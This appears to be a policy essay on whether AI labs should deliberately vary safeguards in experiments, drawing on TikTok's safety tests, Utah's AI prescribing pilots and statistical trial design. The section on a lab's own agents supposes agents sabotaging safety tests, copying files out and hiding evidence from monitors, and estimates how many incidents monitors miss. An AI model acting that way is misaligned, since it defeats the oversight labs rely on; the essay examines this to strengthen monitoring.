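An experiment creates a record that the company had a stronger safeguard, knew who lacked it and chose to leave them without it. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, has used such a record against TikTok. According to Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026), she alleges in an amended lawsuit that the company gave users in the control group an experience that it had "made less safe by design". TikTok confirmed that in some tests part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience", but denied that this made the platform less safe for those users.

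TikTok and New York disagree about the baseline. TikTok compares the control group's protection with what those users had before, so in its view the test took nothing from them, while New York compares it with what the other 90% of users had at the time. On the North West Shelf and in the leaked Facebook plan, leaving most of the system as it was seemed reasonable because nobody yet knew whether the added protection worked. That defence weakens as the protected group grows, since a company that gives a safeguard to nearly everyone appears to have already decided that it works.

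It is unclear how the courts will treat this. Nasca's parents sued TikTok for wrongful death in 2023, and The Next Web reports that a judge dismissed the case under Section 230, a US law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. An appeal is pending. An AI lab might find that defence harder to use, because its own model writes the answers. New York's case relies instead on consumer protection law, and includes a claim that TikTok misrepresented how well its safety tools work (State AG Report, *New York AG's Lawsuit Against TikTok Survives Motion to Dismiss*). *Justice Denies TikTok Motion To Dismiss In New York Suit* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that the court let the counts proceed in May 2025 but struck out some allegations. New York had not yet added the experiments to its case, so the ruling does not show whether they were unlawful.

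A lab faces the same danger if it tells the public that its model has a safeguard while a random group goes without it. Disclosing that it runs such tests could reduce the danger, but a line in the terms of service would not excuse every harm. Investigators are also likely to ask questions like those that US senators Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal put to TikTok in a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2026). The senators accepted that testing for effectiveness is common, but asked whether TikTok had assessed the risks beforehand, why it had included minors, who had approved the test, which metrics it had used and what it had found about the safeguard's effectiveness. A lab that could not answer these questions before a test would have trouble defending the test afterwards.

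New laws could make the duty more explicit. Carville reports that a Senate committee advanced the Kids Online Safety Act in August 2026. The bill would require platforms to take reasonable care to prevent mental health harms to minors. A related bill that the House passed in June covers AI chatbots but does not include this duty.

US regulators already have some power over AI labs. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which could include records of safeguard experiments. Even if nobody was deceived, the agency can act against a practice as unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that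 consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Users can't avoid a weaker safeguard if they don't know they have it, so a lab whose experiment caused substantial harm would have to rely on the benefits of what it learned to justify the experiment.

A lab that never tests its safeguards creates no such record, even if its single policy harms far more people. Lawyers may therefore advise against experiments that would make users safer. But a lab can also be negligent if it fails to look for a danger it should have expected, and without tests it would have no evidence that its safeguard worked.

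## When should a lab vary a safeguard on purpose, and how?

A lab that tests its safeguards on the public may later have to defend the test to a regulator or a court, so it needs to choose carefully which safeguards to test. The experience of fisheries, wildlife agencies and online platforms suggests that a lab should give some users less protection than the baseline only if:

- the result would change a decision, and the lab can say beforehand which results would lead to which decisions;
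- the harm is frequent enough to count, and people can recover from it;
- the harm stays within the arm, so that it doesn't fall on bystanders or on users in other arms;
- independent experts disagree about which arm is better;
- the lab can notice harm and end the trial quickly.

A lab should require all five, because a trial that easily meets four of them can still be indefensible.

Committing to a decision forces the lab to say what the safeguard is for. Doremus points out that managers can't know what information they lack until they identify their goals. She argues that those goals should come from politics, not from the people who run the programme. An experiment can show how many students a filter blocks for each abusive user it stops, but not how many blocked students are too many. If staff don't settle their disagreements about that limit first, they will draw opposite conclusions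 from the same result.

How quickly a lab can stop a trial depends on more than how fast it can change a setting:

extra harms before the trial ends = extra harms per day × (days until harm appears + days until staff check + days to switch back)

Suppose the weaker arm of a trial causes 10 extra harms a day. If harm appears after a day, staff check once a week and switching back takes a day, the arm could run for 9 days and cause up to 90 extra harms. If harm takes 30 days to appear, the arm could run for 38 days and cause up to 380. Switching back can also fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested software upgrades on simulated robots. When an upgrade's behaviour drifted after activation, returning to the old version worked 79.8% of the time. A lab should therefore rehearse the return to the baseline before the trial.

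These strict conditions will rule out some experiments that would have reduced harm overall. Walters would object that the baseline may be just as dangerous. But a lab that can't meet the conditions still has other ways to learn, and the people its experiment would have put at risk would usually have had no say in whether it ran.

### Medical questions and people in crisis

The six safeguards below meet the conditions to very different degrees:

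| Safeguard | Would change a decision | Harm is frequent and reversible | Harm stays within the arm | Experts disagree | Quick to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals of borderline medical questions | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| Replies to users in crisis | Yes | Frequent, but sometimes fatal | Mostly | Yes, between good versions | Yes |
| Age prediction | Yes | Frequent, but sometimes lasting | Mostly | Only about how strict to be | Yes |
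| Biological-weapons classifiers | Yes, for harmless requests | No | No | Only about harmless requests | No |
| Restricted access to cyber capabilities | Yes | No | No | Yes | Access yes, damage no |
| Monitoring of the lab's own AI agents | Yes | Only for small lapses | Not reliably | Mostly about cost | Not if an agent hides its work |

The best safeguard to vary on purpose is the threshold for refusing borderline medical questions, such as how quickly to stop taking an antidepressant or whether two common painkillers are safe together. Refusing too much and answering too freely are both common mistakes, and the best reason to vary the threshold is that nobody knows which does more harm. A refusal may send one person to a pharmacist and another to a website with much worse advice. The best argument against varying it is that a few wrong answers do permanent damage, sometimes to a child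 or elderly parent the user was asking about.

On balance, a lab should vary this threshold, but only after excluding questions where a mistake could kill someone within hours, such as those about overdoses, and questions that suggest the user intends to hurt somebody. Doctors should grade a sample of the answers without knowing which arm each came from.

The lab also has to limit the comparison to users whose requests the two arms would treat differently. Suppose one arm blocks medical requests that a classifier scores above 50, and the other blocks those above 60. Only requests that score between 50 and 60 get different treatment. If 2% of users make such a request, the effect will be hard to detect in a comparison of all users, because the rest never encountered the difference. The classifier scores requests in both arms, so the lab can identify the affected users in each. It should select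 them by their first such request, because a refusal may change what they ask next.

Whether to vary replies to users in crisis is harder to judge. The argument for doing so is that clinicians disagree about what a chatbot should do first, and a company with a billion users is already applying one side's guess to all of them. But some of these users may die, and people in crisis are in a poor position to agree to an experiment.

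The condition about reversible harm, read strictly, prohibits any such trial. It should not apply here if both versions meet a minimum standard set by outside clinicians, because choosing a version without testing it puts the same lives at risk. Before the live trial, a lab should replay old conversations. It should exclude minors from the live trial and include a crisis response in every arm.

### Guessing who is a minor

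Some chatbots estimate from a person's behaviour whether they are under 18 and apply stricter rules to those who seem to be. They commonly mistake adults for minors and minors for adults. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are minors, and the system flags 90 of them along with 45 of the 900 adults. Then a third of the people it restricts are adults, and ten minors get the adult version. A stricter setting might miss only five minors but restrict 135 adults.

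The lab might vary the setting to learn the real numbers, which it needs to choose sensibly between these options. But by loosening the setting, it would deliberately give more minors the adult version, much as TikTok left minors without a protection it had built for people like them.

A lab can get most of the numbers without loosening the safeguard. It could ask a random sample of users to verify their age, including people the system had classed as adults. In this example, about 116 of every 10,000 people classed as adults would turn out to be minors. Some teenagers would lie or leave rather than verify, so the estimate would probably be too low. A lab could also randomise how it asks adults wrongly classed as minors to prove their age, for instance with an identity document or a photograph of their face. It should not randomly assign anyone to a setting that misses more minors.

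### Biology and cybersecurity

The strongest argument for varying a biological-weapons classifier is that it could delay work on a vaccine, and people may die as a result without anyone connecting their deaths to the classifier. A lab that never loosens the classifier can't measure that delay. But a failure during the experiment could kill many people outside it, and the harm would be irreversible. A trial small enough to be tolerable also wouldn't show how many attacks the classifier prevents.

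A lab should therefore keep this classifier fixed for the public until closed tests support a replacement. The lab can still vary things that don't affect which requests get through, such as the wording of the message a blocked student sees or how quickly it reviews appeals.

The case for an experiment is stronger for restricted access to cyber capabilities, because defenders need the same tools as attackers. While a hospital waits for a model that can find flaws in its software, somebody else may find them first. Experts also disagree about whether wide or narrow access leaves the public safer. But most victims of an attack are not users in the experiment, and although a lab can withdraw access in seconds, an attacker still knows about the flaws they have already found.

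Giving the public access at random would be reckless. But if a lab has vetted 200 organisations and can admit only 20 a week, it can randomise the order and compare how many flaws the early and late groups fix. This would measure the benefit to defenders, but it wouldn't show how attackers would use the same model.

### A lab's own agents

Labs also use AI agents internally to write code and do research. These agents carry out long tasks with little supervision, monitored by other systems and some human staff. This work looks ideal for experiments because the lab runs a huge number of tasks, doesn't directly expose customers to the risk, and pays for every hour of human review. It could randomly assign less monitoring to some tasks and see whether anything goes wrong.

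The lab also relies on monitoring to detect incidents, so tasks with less monitoring will probably have fewer recorded incidents even if more occur. An agent that had sabotaged a safety test or copied files out of the company might also have hidden the evidence, and the damage might spread beyond the task or even the lab.

A lab should keep its usual monitoring on every task and add extra monitoring to a random sample. Suppose the monitors find 30 real incidents in 100,000 tasks. Reviewers then closely read 1,000 of the remaining tasks, chosen at random, and find two more. That implies about 200 missed incidents, so the monitors caught only about 13%. Because the estimate rests on two incidents, the true figure could be anywhere from about 4% to 55%, but the lab would know that its monitors miss a large share. It still wouldn't learn about incidents that even careful reviewers can't recognise.

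### Experiments that take nothing away

The extra review is one example of adding a layer for a random group. This design shows what the new layer adds to the existing ones, but not what the existing ones do or how well the new layer would work alone. Suppose the current safeguards stop 90 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a new filter stops half of the other ten. The trial will show that the filter stopped five more attempts, even though it might have stopped 80 by itself. A lab that wanted to replace its old safeguards with this cheaper filter would have to measure its performance alone some other way.

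Adding a layer can also do harm, as killing badgers to protect cattle from tuberculosis may have done, so the lab needs to count wrongly blocked users as well as misuse. Once the layer has clearly worked, the lab should apply it to everyone.

When a lab already plans to introduce a measure gradually, it can randomise the order in which groups receive it. This doesn't lengthen the average wait, provided that the lab didn't invent the delay for the sake of the experiment. The comparison ends when the last group gets the measure. If the rollout takes four weeks and attackers need three months to find a way around the new safeguard, the comparison will cover only the period before they succeed.

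A third design is shadow mode, in which a new classifier runs on live traffic and records what it would have blocked, while the old classifier still does the blocking. Suppose the old one blocks 20,000 of a million requests. The new one would block 6,000, of which 5,000 are the same. Staff can ignore the requests on which the two agree and read a random 300 from each of the other groups:

| Requests | Number | Dangerous requests in a sample of 300 | Estimated dangerous requests |
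|---|---|---|---|
| Only the old classifier blocks | 15,000 | 3 | 150 |
| Only the new classifier would block | 1,000 | 30 | 100 |

If the lab switched, it would allow about 14,850 harmless requests that are now blocked, block about 900 that are now allowed, and let through about 50 more dangerous requests overall. The lab learns this without answering any request that the old classifier would have stopped. The switch would let through an estimated 150 dangerous requests that the old classifier blocks, but that estimate is weak because it depends on three requests. The true number could be anywhere from about 30 to 430, so staff should read many more of the requests that only the old classifier blocks before deciding.

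In the robot simulations, Qin and colleagues found that running upgrades in shadow revealed 40% of the faults that tests in an isolated environment had missed. That is a substantial gain, though simulated robots handling objects don't try to get around their software as people do.

Shadow mode can't show how people would respond to the new classifier. A student blocked by the old classifier will rephrase the question or give up, and the log can't show what that student would have asked after getting an answer. It also doesn't reveal dangerous requests that both classifiers miss. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a similar limit in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* for AI agents that learn only from stored records. Such training avoids the risks of live exploration, but the agents may behave unpredictably if real conditions differ even slightly from those in the records.

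Closed tests expose no public users at all, so a lab can switch a safeguard off completely, which it could never do in the other designs. The price is a longer list of assumptions. In the safety case by Clymer and colleagues, the developer has to argue that:

- the test requests resemble those that real misusers would make;
- the safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in use;
- the paid attackers are more skilled on average than the novices they stand in for, with comparable resources and good incentives;
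- the model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere.

Even if all of these are true, a closed test can't show how many people will attempt misuse, or how many ordinary users will leave because of a strict filter.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah is currently loosening a safeguard in stages. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began using AI to prescribe acne treatments to adults there without a doctor's visit. The safeguard is review by physicians. According to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026), the pilot has three stages:

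| Stage | Patients | Physician review | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation | – |

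To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

By the five conditions, this is a good place to experiment. The usual side effects of acne creams are common and temporary, they affect the person who agreed to use them, and the state can stop the pilot. Experts disagree about prescribing by AI. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the immediate suspension of an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew prescriptions. The board objected that nobody had consulted it and that financial motives had overridden patient safety. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members signed the letter, and denies any financial interest in the outcome. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence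 prescribe acne treatments* reports that the state included board members when it developed the acne pilot.

The pilot can show whether physicians accept the AI's choices, how many patients need a human clinician, and which side effects are common. Because two physicians judge each of the first 100 prescriptions, the state can also learn how often they disagree. If they disagree on 5% of prescriptions, it would be unreasonable to expect the AI to do much better.

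A hundred patients are too few to test the 95% requirement reliably. If physicians would agree with 93% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, the AI still has a 29% chance of passing with at least 95 out of 100. If the long-run rate is exactly 95%, it has a 38% chance of failing.

The rate also depends on what counts as agreement. In the first five months of the renewal pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's own physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations* reports that physicians agreed with only 69% of the AI's decisions to pass a case to them and considered the rest too cautious. If the AI passed on all of the other 28% of cases, total agreement was about 85%.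 The state sensibly welcomed the caution, but a company that had to reach 95% would have a reason to choose the definition that gives the higher rate.

Agreement is also a limited measure of safety, however the state defines it, as the American College of Physicians objected about the renewal pilot. A physician who sees the AI's prescription before forming an opinion may approve one they would never have written. The physician and the AI can also agree and both be wrong if they rely on the same misleading photograph.

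The state learns even less from the requirement of no serious adverse events. If the true rate is one in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 500 patients will have such an event. The company could then treat 100,000 people and seriously harm about 100.

The most important gap is the lack of a comparison group. The order of the stages isn't random, so patients in different stages may differ in other ways. The first people to sign up for an AI prescription are probably unusual, and the software may change between stages. Many acne creams dry the skin, so patients who start them in midwinter may report more irritation regardless of who checks the prescription.

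Errors also become harder to see as review loosens. Suppose that 2% of prescriptions are unsuitable at every stage, and that the AI writes 1,000 a month in the third stage, 20 of them unsuitable. Reviewers who read 100 will find two on average, and about one month in eight they will find none. Someone who looked only at the reports might think that the AI had improved.

Several questions that matter to the state need a comparison that the staged plan doesn't provide:

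| Question | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Does approval beforehand prevent harm that later review doesn't? | Similar patients, randomly assigned to review before or after |
| Does the AI prescribe as well as a physician? | Prescriptions for the same patients by physicians who haven't seen the AI's |
| Does the service clear people's skin? | Similar people who are still waiting for it |
| Does it shorten waits for other patients? | Areas with and without the service |

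The third question is a real problem because people often seek treatment when their acne is at its worst, and many would improve anyway.

Utah could still answer the first question with a small change to its plan. After the first 100 patients, it could randomly assign half of the next 400 to keep approval beforehand and move the other half to review afterwards. The existing plan moves all 400 to review afterwards, so half would have more protection than planned and nobody would have less. With 200 patients in each arm, the state would learn more than it will from the stages alone, but it could reliably detect only a large difference, such as 14 percentage points in the share of patients whose skin clears, and would learn nothing useful about rare harms.

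The same applies to the renewal pilot. Physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The pilot covers 192 drugs, including some for diabetes and depression, and mistakes with those could do much more harm than prescribing an unsuitable acne cream.

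It is not clear how much the results will affect the law. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the programme as a way to gather data in a controlled, 12-month environment before making permanent changes. But Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) reports that the state posted a draft law on clinical AI on 24 November. The acne pilot was then seven weeks old and can't have got past its second stage. The draft would create a category for systems that prescribe "without meaningful review". The state is asking for comments and says the text is not final, so later results could still change it. But if the legislature passes it early in 2027, most of the evidence on the acne pilot's loosest stage will arrive afterwards.

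Nolla's chief medical adviser told KSL that he hopes to offer the service to patients as young as 13 if the data support it. The pilot admits only adults, so its results can't settle whether the service would be safe for younger patients.

### A convenient result

An AI lab has similar reasons to hope that a trial will favor looser safeguards, which mean fewer refusals, happier customers and less spending on review. A small trial will often produce that result without the lab falsifying anything.

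Suppose a lab records 110 bad outcomes under a looser setting and 100 under the current one, in arms of the same size. The gap could easily be due to chance, so the lab can truthfully report that it found no significant increase in harm. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 18 fewer bad outcomes to 38 more under the looser setting, so the trial has not shown that the looser setting is safe.

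Medical researchers deal with this by running a non-inferiority trial, which reverses the burden of proof. Before the trial starts, they choose the largest increase in harm they would accept, and they adopt the new treatment only if the whole range falls below that limit. With a limit of ten extra bad outcomes, the lab in this example would have to keep its current setting. A small trial then makes it harder for a lab to justify loosening a safeguard, because fewer users produce a wider range.

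Before the trial begins, the lab should write a plan that states the limit and the main outcome, and register it with an outside body. A lab that measures ten unrelated outcomes has a 40% chance of finding at least one difference by luck, and it could publish only that one. The current safeguard should return automatically on a fixed date unless the result meets the agreed standard. Otherwise, a looser setting can stay in place after an unclear result, as the higher catch limits did in New Zealand.

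Stopping rules need as much care. A lab that hopes to loosen a safeguard may stop the trial as soon as the results look good, or extend it after bad results in the hope of better ones. Someone outside the product team should receive the running count of harms and have the power to end the trial. The product team shouldn't see early results on usage or revenue, because they would tempt it to argue for an extension.

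Doremus also calls for periodic reviews of whether a large programme is still justified. With only an outside review at the start, a lab could call a loose setting a trial and renew it every six months. She also proposes general rules for when managers may experiment, so they don't have to argue each case from scratch. A lab could publish a standing policy listing the safeguards it will never weaken for a test.

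Two recent arrangements give outsiders some of the access they would need. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access much like an employee's, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models. OpenAI says in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that these organisations will publish independently, though it can redact confidential information and request delays.

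Evaluators inside a lab could keep a copy of the registered plan, check that the lab followed it, and compare the published figures with the original data. These checks would be valuable, but evaluators with permission to look and publish couldn't stop a trial unless the lab also gave them that power. Some trials also need expertise outside AI. A trial of crisis replies needs independent clinicians, and one that involves teenagers needs people who know how to protect them.

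Utah has some powers that outsiders invited by a lab lack. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets state-vetted auditors check Nolla's results using de-identified patient data. Nolla can't change its safety protocol without the state's signature. Its terms of service can't exclude liability for harm its AI causes, so the company has a financial reason to avoid mistakes. An AI lab could accept the same liability term for users in the arm of an experiment with weaker safeguards.

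### Does publishing results help attackers?

A lab may object that publishing an experiment helps people who want to misuse the model. If the lab reports that a classifier misses a certain kind of request, or that blocked users succeed after three attempts, attackers will know where to concentrate. The registered plan could be worse, because attackers would learn from it that a weaker arm exists while they can still look for it.

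This is a good objection for biology and cybersecurity, where one capable reader could do great damage, but a weak one for replies to people in crisis or to questions about painkillers. Few attackers would benefit from learning which reply led more people to call a helpline, and other companies could use the result to protect their own users.

Most of what outsiders need to know is of little use to an attacker. A lab can register the full plan privately with its evaluators. After the trial has ended and everyone has the same safeguard again, it can publish the question, the size of each arm, the harms and the decision, leaving out exact thresholds and working jailbreaks. Determined attackers learn about a safeguard by testing it anyway, so secrecy often delays them less than it hinders researchers who might suggest a fix.

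Secrecy also protects the lab from embarrassment, and outsiders can't tell whether it withheld results for that reason or because they were dangerous. The evaluators should therefore see the complete results and state in their own report how much the lab removed and whether they agreed that it was dangerous. If they didn't agree, readers should be suspicious of a reassuring summary.
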